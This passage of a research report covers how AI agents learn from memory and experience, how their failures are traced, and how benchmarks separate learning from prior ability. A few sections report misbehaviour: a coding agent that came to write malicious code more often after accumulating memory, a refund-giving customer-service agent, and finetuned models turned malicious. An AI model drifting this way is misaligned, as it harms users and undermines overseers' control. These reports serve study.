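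The agent's surroundings change too. A website may have new content or be down, colleagues may have edited the database, and the failed run may have altered files that the agent read earlier. Restoring a saved copy of the environment helps only if the copy is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this in an experiment without a language model. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored it, and had a fixed program continue. Tools in the simulation failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. Although the saved and restored states matched exactly, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate.

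The saved copy had left out the position in the sequence of pseudo-random numbers that decided when tools failed. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every continuation matched. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they all started from the same wrong position and therefore agreed. Comparing only final results would also have missed it, because the program retried failed tools and got the same final grade every time. No one has measured whether such differences change what a real agent does.

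### Changing one step and rerunning many times

Canale and Soulis have a good procedure for dealing with luck. They restore the environment to the moment before the suspected step, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the same agent carry on to the end. They do this five times. Then they do the same five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points:

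$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{c - p}{5},$$

where $c$ is the number of successes with the correction and $p$ the number with the placebo.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed replacing the email at step 43. With Grok 4.7's version, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five when it repeated its original action (the placebo), so the correction scored +80 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had the agent look up an order it hadn't checked at step 34, which led to three successes out of five, compared with none for the placebo (+60). Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, but succeeded three times out of five with the placebo, so this correction scored −60.

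Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average, +51.3 points, but the differences among the 13 models were too small to establish a ranking. There were five failures that no model repaired. GPT-6 Astra was the most likely to choose the step that most other models chose, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs, so agreement among models about a step is a poor substitute for testing it.

Fixing a run by changing one step doesn't prove that the step caused the failure. In the example with the deleted orders, changing step 8 so that the agent checked what "T" meant would make the run succeed, although step 8 might contain no mistake. To find the earliest fixable error, a developer would also have to test the earlier steps.

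Catching the wrong step in time can also be harder than finding it afterwards. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch runs step by step, without knowing how they would end, and let them replace one action just before that action took irreversible effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the failing runs fell from +45.2 to +30.6. It often used its one replacement early to make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

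An agent can succeed on a rerun by chance, so testing a correction requires a comparison with reruns that lack it. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections to a step and counts the step as causal if at least one turns failure into success. That rule is reasonable when re-execution is deterministic, as with a Python program. But if an agent would recover 20% of the time anyway, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five reruns will succeed even if the corrections do nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by having the agent choose its action at the step again many times and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its tests so far use only synthetic examples with known causes.

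Rerunning takes a lot of computation. The failed runs in ReplayRCA average 66 steps. Testing one step halfway through, with five corrected continuations and five placebos, takes about 330 further steps, five times as many as the original run. Testing every step this way would take about 22,000 steps, or 335 times as many.

The point of no return takes less work to find. Once failure is inevitable it stays inevitable, so a developer can restart the agent several times from the halfway point, see whether it ever succeeds, and keep halving the part of the run that could contain the point of no return. About seven restart points would cover 66 steps. But a few failures don't prove that success was impossible. An agent with a 45% chance of success from some point would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

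*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test for mistakes that come from the context, much like the analyst's reruns with and without the note about cents. It edits the text the model sees at one decision and resamples only that decision, so each sample takes one model call instead of rerunning the rest of the run.

The edited history must still match the state of the world, though. If a developer removes the misreading at step 3 from the agent's context but restores the database as it stood after step 9, the agent will read that it understood the code correctly and then find the telephone orders gone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the rerun has to start before the misreading to measure its full effect. They also found no reports, for any of the rerun methods they reviewed, of how often a restored but unedited run matched the original. ReplayRCA does check that every recorded observation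 comes back identical before it changes anything. This is possible because its shop is a deterministic simulation, whereas a live website may return different observations.

### Interactive debuggers

Programmers normally find bugs by pausing a program, inspecting it and changing something to see what happens. Several research tools let developers do the same with agents. AGDebugger, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, saves the agents' state before each message, so a user can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there.

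Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave eight people half an hour each and a list of the agents' known errors to steer a failing team of agents to the right answer. All eight edited messages, and they rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. Only two got the right answer, both by editing a message near the start. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents' replies varied and an effect might appear only several turns later. This is to be expected, since they made one change and ran it once. The debugging tool they used also can't reverse actions in the outside world, such as an email already sent.

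In an earlier part of the study, six people searched two failed runs for errors, one with the full tool and one with a version that only displayed the messages. They described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) had more success with bugs in the scaffold. This debugger shows the agent's exchanges with the model and with its tools side by side, summarises each event in a sentence, and displays every change to the code the agent is working on. In a study of twelve students and doctoral candidates, participants found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger, compared with 2 of 12 with ordinary logs, and reported much less frustration when using the debugger. In one case, a tool reported success without applying the agent's change to the code. The log message looked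 fine, but the debugger showed that the code hadn't changed.

The two groups scored almost the same, 67% and 64%, on questions about what an agent had done and why. Better displays may at least save time. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' traces in an average of 44.0 seconds with a visual display called VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the agent's own terminal display.

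## Can people read what an agent has learned?

Even a debugger that displays one run clearly would show the note about cents only as a line present in the manager's session from the start. To find out what else the agent might get wrong, the company has to examine the learned state itself. People can read much of it because many agents store what they learn as ordinary text. It is much harder to tell from the text how the agent will use it.

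### Notes, code, prompts and weights

Anyone who knows the database can read the note "prices are stored in cents" and decide whether it is true. But they can't tell from the note which tables the agent will apply it to, how often the agent will use it, or whether the scaffold will load it at all. The company would have to run the agent with and without the note to find out.

Developers can both read and test a skill written as code. For example, they can check that a routine for converting the price column to dollars returns 42.50 for the kettle. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses such tests in one of its reference systems, where a model writes a Python program for each kind of puzzle and the system keeps the program only if it reproduces the examples already seen. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A routine that always divides by a hundred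 would pass any number of tests drawn from the online orders table. Passing tests also doesn't show that the agent will call the routine at the right moment. Developers can test a skill written as prose instructions only by running the whole agent.

Developers can see how a prompt has changed by using a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a text. If the agent began making a mistake on Tuesday and one instruction changed on Monday night, they can restore the old line and rerun the failed task. A diff is less useful when a component such as the Refiner in Continual Harness rewrites a whole prompt, because nearly every line may differ. Instructions also interact, so a new line asking for quick answers could lead the agent to stop looking up table descriptions, even though the line doesn't mention them.

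Weights are by far the hardest to read. A developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the result is an enormous list of numbers, and no entry corresponds to a fact such as "wholesale prices are in dollars". Researchers therefore compare the behavior of the two versions of the model, or their activations on the same text.

Such comparisons can find changes that nobody intended. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to give wrong advice in one narrow area, such as health or car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions as well. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had become more active after the training, and found one associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original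 model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced them. However, the researchers already knew about the malicious answers and had questions that triggered them.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text before and after finetuning. When they added the average difference to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the training data. This comparison can reveal roughly what a model was trained on, even to someone who hasn't seen the data. The signal largely faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. Cursor's Composer is probably closer to this mixed case, because it learns from many programmers doing varied work.

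### How the note about cents takes hold

When the agent wrote its note, it had the number 4250, the description of a column in the online orders table, and a question about kettles. It kept five words and dropped the table's name, which would have looked redundant because nobody had asked about wholesale invoices yet. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) identifies the general difficulty that Claude must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

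In the next step, retrieval, the scaffold loads the company's whole notes file into every session because the file is short, so the note reaches every employee. A larger store would need a search, but it would probably return this note too, since a note about prices closely matches a question about average prices.

The agent then uses the note, divides 3100 by a hundred, and reports $31. Suppose the manager notices nothing and replies "thanks". If the company's agent reviews its sessions in the background, as Hermes does, it finds two price questions that ended without a complaint. It might then write a skill called "reporting average prices", with division by a hundred as a step. If the company also retrains the model on users' reactions, the manager's thanks may count as a reward for dividing.

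By this stage, deleting the note would no longer fix the agent. The skill would still contain the division, and the new weights might favour it even without the skill. The evidence for dividing would also look stronger than at the start, because the agent would now have several apparently successful sessions in which it divided by a hundred, even though all but one of them could be wrong.

The trace of the manager's session doesn't show how this began, because the number 4250 and the column description are in another employee's trace. An investigator who applied failure attribution methods perfectly would get no further than the division, or the moment the agent accepted the note, because nothing in the five words points to the online orders table.

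Some products do record the connection. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the service logs every change to an agent's memory, so a developer can tell which agent and session a memory came from. With that log, the company could trace the note to the kettle session and see what the agent had left out. But the link has to survive later edits. If a background review merges the note with three others and the log names only the review, the investigator would end up at the review instead of the kettle session.

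### Anthropic's experiments with memory

Anthropic published its study on November 6, 2026. It uses "memory" for knowledge that an agent gains from experience and stores in readable form across sessions, which excludes changes to weights and the compaction of a single conversation. As PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) explains in its summary for Korean developers, the study separates four layers:

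- transcripts, which are the raw record of requests, actions and observations
- notes that the agent chose to write
- reorganised versions of that material, such as a wiki with linked pages
- a short text that the scaffold puts into the context at the start of every session

The transcripts matter most to anyone checking the agent's knowledge, because they preserve what the agent observed before it interpreted it.

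One experiment closely resembles the sales database example. The agent answered a series of questions by querying a database, with a new session for each question, and only the files in its memory directory carried over. Average reward rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.564 to about 0.82 for the older Claude Opus 5. The gain, meaning the score with learned state minus the score without it, was large for all three models, which shows that notes can make an agent considerably better at working with a particular database.

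Unlike the company's agent, the agent received the correct answer after each of its own and could then write its notes. With that feedback, the company's agent would have learned of its mistake after the first wholesale question and could have corrected the note. But employees who ask an agent for an average price usually don't know it, so they can't provide that feedback.

Anthropic also had Claude models play the video game Pokémon Red, where an agent has to remember places and plans over a long run. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules that it had tested, while the older one tended to save information that it could already see on the screen. A stronger model would probably play better whatever it saved, so the comparison doesn't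 establish that having fewer files helped. Fewer files do make the memory easier to check, because a person is more likely to read 10 files carefully than 413.

An incorrect note could also make an agent repeat a mistake. In one experiment, a note gave the wrong location for something, and the agent kept following it down the wrong path until an offline review caught the error. Such errors can last because each session starts afresh. The agent reads the note, goes to the wrong place and runs out of time. Unless it writes down that the note was wrong, the next session begins with the same note and no record of the failure.

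Anthropic tried giving the models explicit rules for managing their memory, such as to read their notes, test their assumptions and save findings they had verified. With more detailed rules, an older model's score on one task rose from 0.364 to 0.641. Stronger models, however, often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules. Lorica concludes that developers should revisit their memory instructions whenever they switch models. That seems right, because rules tuned for one model could make the next one perform worse.

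The document experiments tested whether an agent benefits from organising what it has read. On 25 questions about a company's documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with both a wiki and a search tool, and 53% with search alone. With so few questions, the eight-point difference could depend on a handful of them. On questions about mergers, which required facts from several documents, the figures were 87% with a wiki and 73% with search. PyTorchKR notes that the wiki brought no clear benefit where a single document usually held the answer. Building and maintaining a wiki also takes computation, and the wiki can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

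In another task, several agents filled in a shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote some of each other's work. The finished table held 41 of the 57 required facts. When the agents built one page per contract and quoted the terms word for word, they recorded all 57. Since both the layout and the quoting changed, it isn't clear how much each contributed. A reader could easily overlook the 16 missing facts, because every cell in a table can be accurate even when other facts have been lost. According to Anthropic's product page, multiple agents can now work on the same memory store without overwriting one another.

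### Dreaming

The offline review that caught the wrong location is an example of what Anthropic calls "dreaming". Between sessions, a model rereads old transcripts and notes, corrects errors, merges duplicates, links related pages and decides what the agent should see at the start of the next session. Anthropic introduced the feature as a research preview in May 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it could find patterns across many agents' sessions that no single agent would notice, including recurring mistakes. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, writes that OpenAI also introduced dreaming in 2026, and that both companies were following Nous Research's Hermes Agent.

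Dreaming is useful because the reviewing model has more evidence than the agent had, not because it resembles sleep. An agent in the middle of a task has evidence of one failure, whereas a reviewer with ten transcripts can detect that the agent followed the same note and failed the same way ten times.

Whether dreaming would repair the note about cents depends on what the reviewer reads. If it reads only notes, it will find nothing that contradicts this one and might rewrite it as "all prices are in cents". If it rereads the kettle transcript, it will find that the column description applied to the online orders table. The later wholesale sessions would not help, because nobody complained in them, so they would look like further evidence that the note is correct.

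Repeated revision can degrade an agent's memory. Lenton and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on a series of generated puzzles in which a memory that the model kept rewriting first helped and then made performance worse. Each rewrite starts from a text that earlier rewrites may have distorted, so it makes sense to keep the original transcripts even after the agent has summarised them. Revision also makes the memory harder for people to review. An employee who approved the notes file on Friday may find on Monday that the agent has reworded old claims and added new ones.

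### Knowledge that never reaches the agent

An agent's memory can contain exactly what it needs without affecting what it does. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, of the company Unify, found a clear case of this with Continual-ARC, a benchmark that measures whether agents get better at puzzles they see repeatedly.

Each puzzle asks the agent to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The benchmark presents 25 kinds of puzzle eight times each, with a new grid every time and long gaps in between. The agent gets one penalty point for each demonstration it requests and each wrong answer, and it gets 16 for a puzzle it never solves. An agent that remembered the rule could solve a returning kind of puzzle without any penalty. The researchers compared each agent's penalty points with those the same agent got when they erased its memory before every puzzle.

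An agent that combined the model GLM-5.3 Flash with a scaffold called prime-agent solved nearly every puzzle and stored a written rule for every kind it encountered. But the scaffold showed the model only six memory entries at a time, and it selected them before it had any information about which puzzle was next. The model received the relevant rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions (26%) when a puzzle returned and the rule was available. On the other 114, it had to work the rule out again. Someone reading the memory would have found a full set of rules and reasonably concluded that the agent had learned them.

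The researchers looked at what three scaffolds stored when running another model, GPT-6 Luna, and found a different problem in each. In prime-agent, an entry survived to later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which it never did. Hermes Agent loaded its skills every time, but they contained general advice that had no effect on spending. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, never moved anything into long-term memory.

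The agents did much better when the researchers instructed them to write a program for each kind of puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. With these instructions, all three scaffolds using GPT-6 Luna cut their spending on returning puzzles by 62% to 72%. The weaker default results came from the default instructions and the models' judgement about what to save, not from an inability to store things. The default results may also understate what prime-agent can do, because its Python skills, including the one for refining its memory, failed to load in these runs.

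Lenton and colleagues also compared keeping notes with changing a model's weights. They had the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempt puzzles, prompted GLM for the action it would have taken in each situation, and trained Qwen to imitate the replies. The table shows the share of spending each method saved relative to a version of the same agent that kept nothing.

| Model and method | Returning puzzles | New kinds of puzzle |
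|---|---|---|
| GLM, default memory | 25% | 0% |
| GLM, replaying stored demonstrations | 44% | −2% |
| GLM, told to save tested programs | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen, default memory | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, retrained weights | 57% | 29% |

Replaying old demonstrations requires no judgement from the model, yet it saved more than the memory GLM managed itself. On kinds of puzzle the agents had never encountered, the 29% from retraining is the only figure in the table clearly above zero. The retrained Qwen solved 47 to 52 of 100 new puzzles, depending on the attempt, compared with 13 to 26 before training. Part of that improvement came from learning to operate the scaffold, which the untrained model did badly.

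In this experiment, the learning that carried over to new problems was in the weights, where nobody can read it, while the readable notes and programs helped only with problems the agent had already seen. That is a problem for anyone who wants agents to keep their knowledge in readable form, but it is too early to assume the result holds generally. The models were fairly small, the retraining depended on a stronger model as teacher, and a rule for one grid puzzle is of little use in another. Much of what an office agent needs to learn is closer to the database task, where the same tables recur and a note about one of them can be useful for years.

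### Notes that stop being true

A note can also become false while its text stays the same. Suppose the company converts its online orders table to dollars. The agent now reports the price of a kettle as 42 cents, based on a note that was correct when written. Bronsdon reports that two weeks after he gave his own agent a memory, it told him a vendor approval was still pending, although he had cleared it a week earlier.

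In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage such notes can do. They simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each task, then changed which tool was right without announcing it. While the old choices were wrong, an agent that kept every memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory.

Their explanation fits in one inequality. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves the outdated memory and $\eta$ the probability that it then follows it. Let $b$ be the improvement in its success rate that it gets from memories that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

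$$\xi\eta > b.$$

If the agent retrieves the note about cents for 90% of questions about online prices and follows it half the time, the note spoils 45% of the answers. The agent's other notes would have to raise its success rate by at least 45 percentage points to make up for it.

Letting new memories replace old ones also gave a success rate of 21.0% in this test. The agent saved a memory only after a success, and it had hardly any new successes while it followed the outdated memory. Zhou and colleagues' system, TEPA, counts failures as evidence too. Once enough recent results contradict a memory, TEPA stops using it and keeps it in an archive, where people can still read it. This raised the success rate to 95.0%.

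In a similar test with users' changing preferences, an agent that kept everything in memory scored 13.8% after the preferences reversed. An agent with no memory scored 83.7%, and one whose memory TEPA managed scored 87.2%. Over the whole test, however, TEPA did no better than having no memory.

The agents in these tests were simple deterministic programs, whereas a language model might notice that an old note no longer works. Zhou and colleagues ran one test in which a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3% right when the memory kept both old and new facts, and 89.0% when only the current ones were available. This shows that outdated facts made the model less accurate, but the test had no condition without memory, so it doesn't show whether the model would have done better with no memory at all.

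TEPA also has to detect when two memories are about the same thing. If it files the note about cents under "price units", evidence from the wholesale table would count against the note, and TEPA might withdraw it even though it is true of online orders. Filing it under "price units in the online orders table" would let TEPA keep both facts, but the agent that wrote the note left out the table's name, so TEPA would need to get it from somewhere else.

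### Drift in safety behaviour

Accumulated experience can change an agent's safety as well as its accuracy. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent on requests for malicious software before and after it had built up a memory from its own work. It refused 99.4% of the requests at first and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights stayed the same, so the change came from what the agent had stored. This result is for one agent built on a 2025 model, and newer models may be more or less affected.

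The same researchers describe a customer service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings. The agent began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. A manager who reviewed that memory entry by entry could have approved all of it, since the customers who got refunds really had given high ratings.

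## How can one tell learning from ability the agent already had?

An agent's notes can be accurate without making it better at its job. Suppose the sales database agent answered 60% of employees' questions correctly in March and 75% in June, and its developers say that it learned from experience. Nobody has measured how the same agent would have scored on June's questions if it had kept nothing from its earlier work. If it would still have scored 75%, experience contributed nothing to the improvement, whereas a score of 65% would mean that experience accounts for ten of the 15 points.

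To measure an agent's gain, a company can run a stateless baseline, which is the same agent on the same tasks with nothing carried over, and subtract the baseline's score from the agent's.

### Other reasons for a rising score

| What else could raise the score | What might have happened at the company | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model | The provider replaced the model in May | Use one model for both runs |
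| More attempts or computation | The agent now tries each query three times | Give the baseline the same budget |
| Easier tasks | Employees learned to ask clearer questions | Use the same questions for both runs |
| Test answers in the training data | The test questions came from a public database | Use new or disguised material |
| Human edits | An engineer rewrote the table descriptions | Make the same edits for both runs, or none |

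If the company runs June's agent on June's questions with and without its notes, both runs use the same model, questions and engineer's edits, so none of these can explain a difference in scores. Answers the model already knew would raise both scores, which could hide real learning by leaving little room for improvement.

Computation is harder to equalise, because an agent with a memory usually reads more text and takes extra steps. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) therefore separately measures how much an agent improves just by trying again. Only improvement beyond that amount is evidence that the memory helps.

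Adding text to an agent's prompt can itself change how the agent behaves. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) tested an agent that drives a simulated car through highway merges. It avoided a collision in 51% of 100 runs without memory, and in 66% and 67% with two kinds of memory from earlier drives. When Jia and Li replaced the memories with irrelevant text of the same length, the agent avoided a collision in 80% of runs. With a one-line instruction to be cautious, it did so in 98%. A script that always slowed down and used no model also reached 98%.

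They also rebuilt the memories from ten separate sets of practice drives. Each kind of memory beat no memory with only one of the ten sets, the one that had produced the promising first result. On average, memory lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The decisive tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, in one simulator, and a stronger model may be less affected by irrelevant text. But the test with filler takes little effort, and few studies of agent memory include it.

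For decades, human edits have made it hard to tell whether a program improved itself. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but much of its success depended on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand, according to Ren and colleagues. AI companies now employ "forward-deployed engineers", who adapt a general model to a customer's data and repair what fails. *S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark paper, reports that human engineers largely close the gap between a capable model and a working system. When an agent improves over several months, the customer may be seeing the engineers' work rather than the agent's learning.

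Help that is still available during the test causes a similar problem. In *AhaBench* (2026), where agents try to work out the hidden explanation of a story, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 12.57 points higher with experience than without it on the same stories. But every model lost much of the gain it had shown with hints once the hints were removed.

### How Continual Learning Bench measures gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made the comparison with a stateless baseline one of their two main measures. Their benchmark, published in June 2026, has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems:

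- **Databases:** The agent answers 40 questions about a product database with obscure table and column names. A migration changes the database after question 20.
- **Software:** It fixes 19 bugs in two open-source projects, finishing one project before starting the other.
- **Poker:** It plays 120 hands against opponents who each follow fixed rules. The opponents change along the way, and two of them return later.
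- **Radio monitoring:** It maps the transmitters in a radio band from 90 scans. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so it has to remember those it can't currently detect.
- **Epidemiology:** It estimates survival rates for an invented disease from 20 datasets. They come from five studies, each with its own column names and a biased sample of patients.
- **Sales:** It makes 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer with three stores. Each year it sees the past year's sales of only one store.

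In every task, the problems share a structure that the agent isn't told about but can discover. Asawa and colleagues chose structures that a model could not have learned in training, because otherwise a stronger model would look like a better learner. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that knowledge from early problems would help with later ones.

The database task contains almost exactly the trap that the company's agent fell into. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two product groups are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. It gets no reward for a wrong answer and

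$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}$$

for a correct one. An agent that remembers where the database records verified purchases can count them with one query, for a reward of 0.93. An agent starting afresh needs two or three queries and gets 0.87 or 0.80. The migration then adds a new column with updated electronics prices but leaves the old one in place, so an agent that relies on its old notes can still get a price, only the wrong one.

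The raw gain is the difference in reward on each problem, added up over the sequence:

$$g = \sum_t \left(r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}\right).$$

Rewards in poker and epidemiology have different scales, so Asawa and colleagues also express the gain as a share of headroom, the distance between the baseline and the maximum. With bars for averages,

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with}} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}.$$

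Suppose experience raises one agent's score from 0.5 to 0.6 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, and the maximum is 1. The first agent achieved $0.1/0.5 = 0.20$ of its possible improvement and the second achieved $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so the second learned more. Anyone choosing between them would still want the first, because its final score is higher.

Here the raw gains, 0.1 and 0.2, rank the agents in the same order, but the two measures can give different rankings. An agent that rises from 0.8 to 0.88 has a raw gain of 0.08 but captures 0.40 of its headroom. The formula also magnifies losses near the top of the scale, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 comes out as −2.

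### What the benchmark found

The simplest way to give an agent experience is to leave the whole history of the run in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. Asawa and colleagues compared this with several systems that manage memory. One gives the model a notepad to update, Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a "playbook" after each problem. They also tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows.

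The figures below come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November 2026 and differ slightly from the paper's. A reward of 0% means doing as well as GPT-5.4 with no experience. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30.43 |
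| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 18.5% | 24.1% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 13.2% | 18.2% | $31.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $62.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27.21 |

Keeping the full history gave the highest reward with both models. Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems, and the results support this for the notepad and for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history. The comparison with Mem0 is closer, because Mem0 has a lower reward than the full history but a higher gain, due to its lower baseline. In the paper, the two gains were practically equal, at 20.2% and 20.1%, with wide margins of error.

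The sequences contain 12 to 120 problems, few enough that much of the history can fit in the context. An agent that works for months would have to leave some of its history out, so the result doesn't show that memory systems are useless for such agents.

None of the leaderboard's 12 systems uses a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, although Snorkel AI's other leaderboards already list GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may benefit more from a memory, so the ranking could change. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reuses the six tasks but mixes them and makes them harder, and notes that its results are not strictly comparable with the original scores. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page covers a different benchmark with nearly the same name. That benchmark, by Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether a model can use new information placed in its context, which involves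 no learning from past runs.

Results on the individual tasks show why one needs both reward and gain. On the software task, ACE had the highest total reward (11.6 out of 19), but it would have scored 10.0 with no experience. Mem0 scored 11.1 but gained almost twice as much. On the epidemiology task, the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score but the largest gain of any system, because its baseline was even lower. A developer who reported only the gain could make it look like the best system on that task.

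Experience sometimes made agents perform much worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the game's betting unit), but it would have won about 317 had it played each hand without memory of earlier hands.

In the sales task, one agent overreacted by giving most weight to its latest feedback, even when it had several years of evidence. It concluded that it had forecast too many sales of king-size beds in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its score dropped slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had forecast too few and predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580.

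On the benchmark, Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it, so an unusually low score in that single baseline run would inflate every gain calculated from it. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) instead uses the average of five stateless runs as its baseline.

### A head start or a better result

Whether an agent appears to have learned can depend on when the test stops. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. The agents included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each agent worked through every sequence twice, once with its files and conversation carried over between problems and once with a fresh start on each problem. The researchers gave the datasets neutral names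 to stop the models from recognising well-known ones and applying solutions from their training.

A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with experience were ahead by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions (+7.6 points), while the other four ended between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better.

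Most of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner, by more than eight minutes in some cases. When Qin and colleagues matched the number of solutions each agent had tried, the advantage shrank for all five agents. When they measured time and score from the first working solution, the advantage became negative for every agent. Experience had helped the agents reach a working solution sooner, but it hadn't made them better at improving it.

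A head start is useful when time is short, and a developer could fairly call these agents faster. Calling them more capable would be an exaggeration for four of the five. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the small differences for the other agents could be due to chance.

They also tested whether the content of an agent's experience mattered. Before each forecasting problem, a fresh agent received summaries of relevant earlier work, summaries from an unrelated set of problems, or none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated summaries improved the final result by similar amounts compared with no summaries. As with the driving agent, someone who had only compared memory with no memory would have credited the lessons with an improvement that unrelated text also produced.

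### Knowledge, evidence and progress

An agent can learn more about its surroundings without being able to do more in them. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) measured both knowledge and ability in the video game Outer Wilds, where a player explores a small solar system until the sun explodes after 22 minutes. Everything then resets except what the player knows, and the player can reach many places only after learning how to get there.

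The researchers ran agents through eight of these loops. After each loop, they counted the places the agent had reached and the "rumors" it had uncovered, short facts that the game records in a log. They also asked it 164 questions about the game's world. For every answer, the agent had to cite the moment in its recorded play when it learned the fact. Two language models then judged whether the cited images supported the answer.

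With GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of questions the agent answered correctly rose from 14.6% after the first loop to 26.8% after the eighth. The agent uncovered nine rumors in the first three loops and none after that, although the number of places it had reached kept growing, from 44 to 57, and its memory grew from 618 records to 1,046. The agent was therefore still learning at the end if judged by its answers, but had stopped after the third loop if judged by the rumors it uncovered.

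The judges accepted the evidence for only 26 to 30 (59% to 68%) of the agent's 44 correct answers after the eighth loop. The others may have been good guesses, or facts the model had read about the game during training. For example, none of its three correct answers about timing had adequate support, and any guide to the game would mention the length of a loop. Checking citations therefore helps to separate learning from earlier knowledge when researchers can't disguise the test material, but it doesn't do so fully, because a model could already know a fact and then find a scene that supports it.

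The agent also didn't always need new experience to reach new correct answers. Of the 21 questions it first got right after the third loop, it answered 12 by citing only evidence from earlier loops. It may have been making better use of old recordings, a form of learning that a count of new discoveries would not include.

Yu and Tian ran each version of the agent only once. The version without the long-term memory reached 47 places instead of 57, but it also had no information about the questions, so we can't tell from this comparison what the memory contributed.

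### Whether agents improve by testing themselves

The company's agent rarely gets feedback on whether its answers were right. If it could test itself and judge the results accurately, it might improve without that feedback. *S³Gym* examines this with seven text-based games, including versions of Minesweeper, Tetris and Snake.

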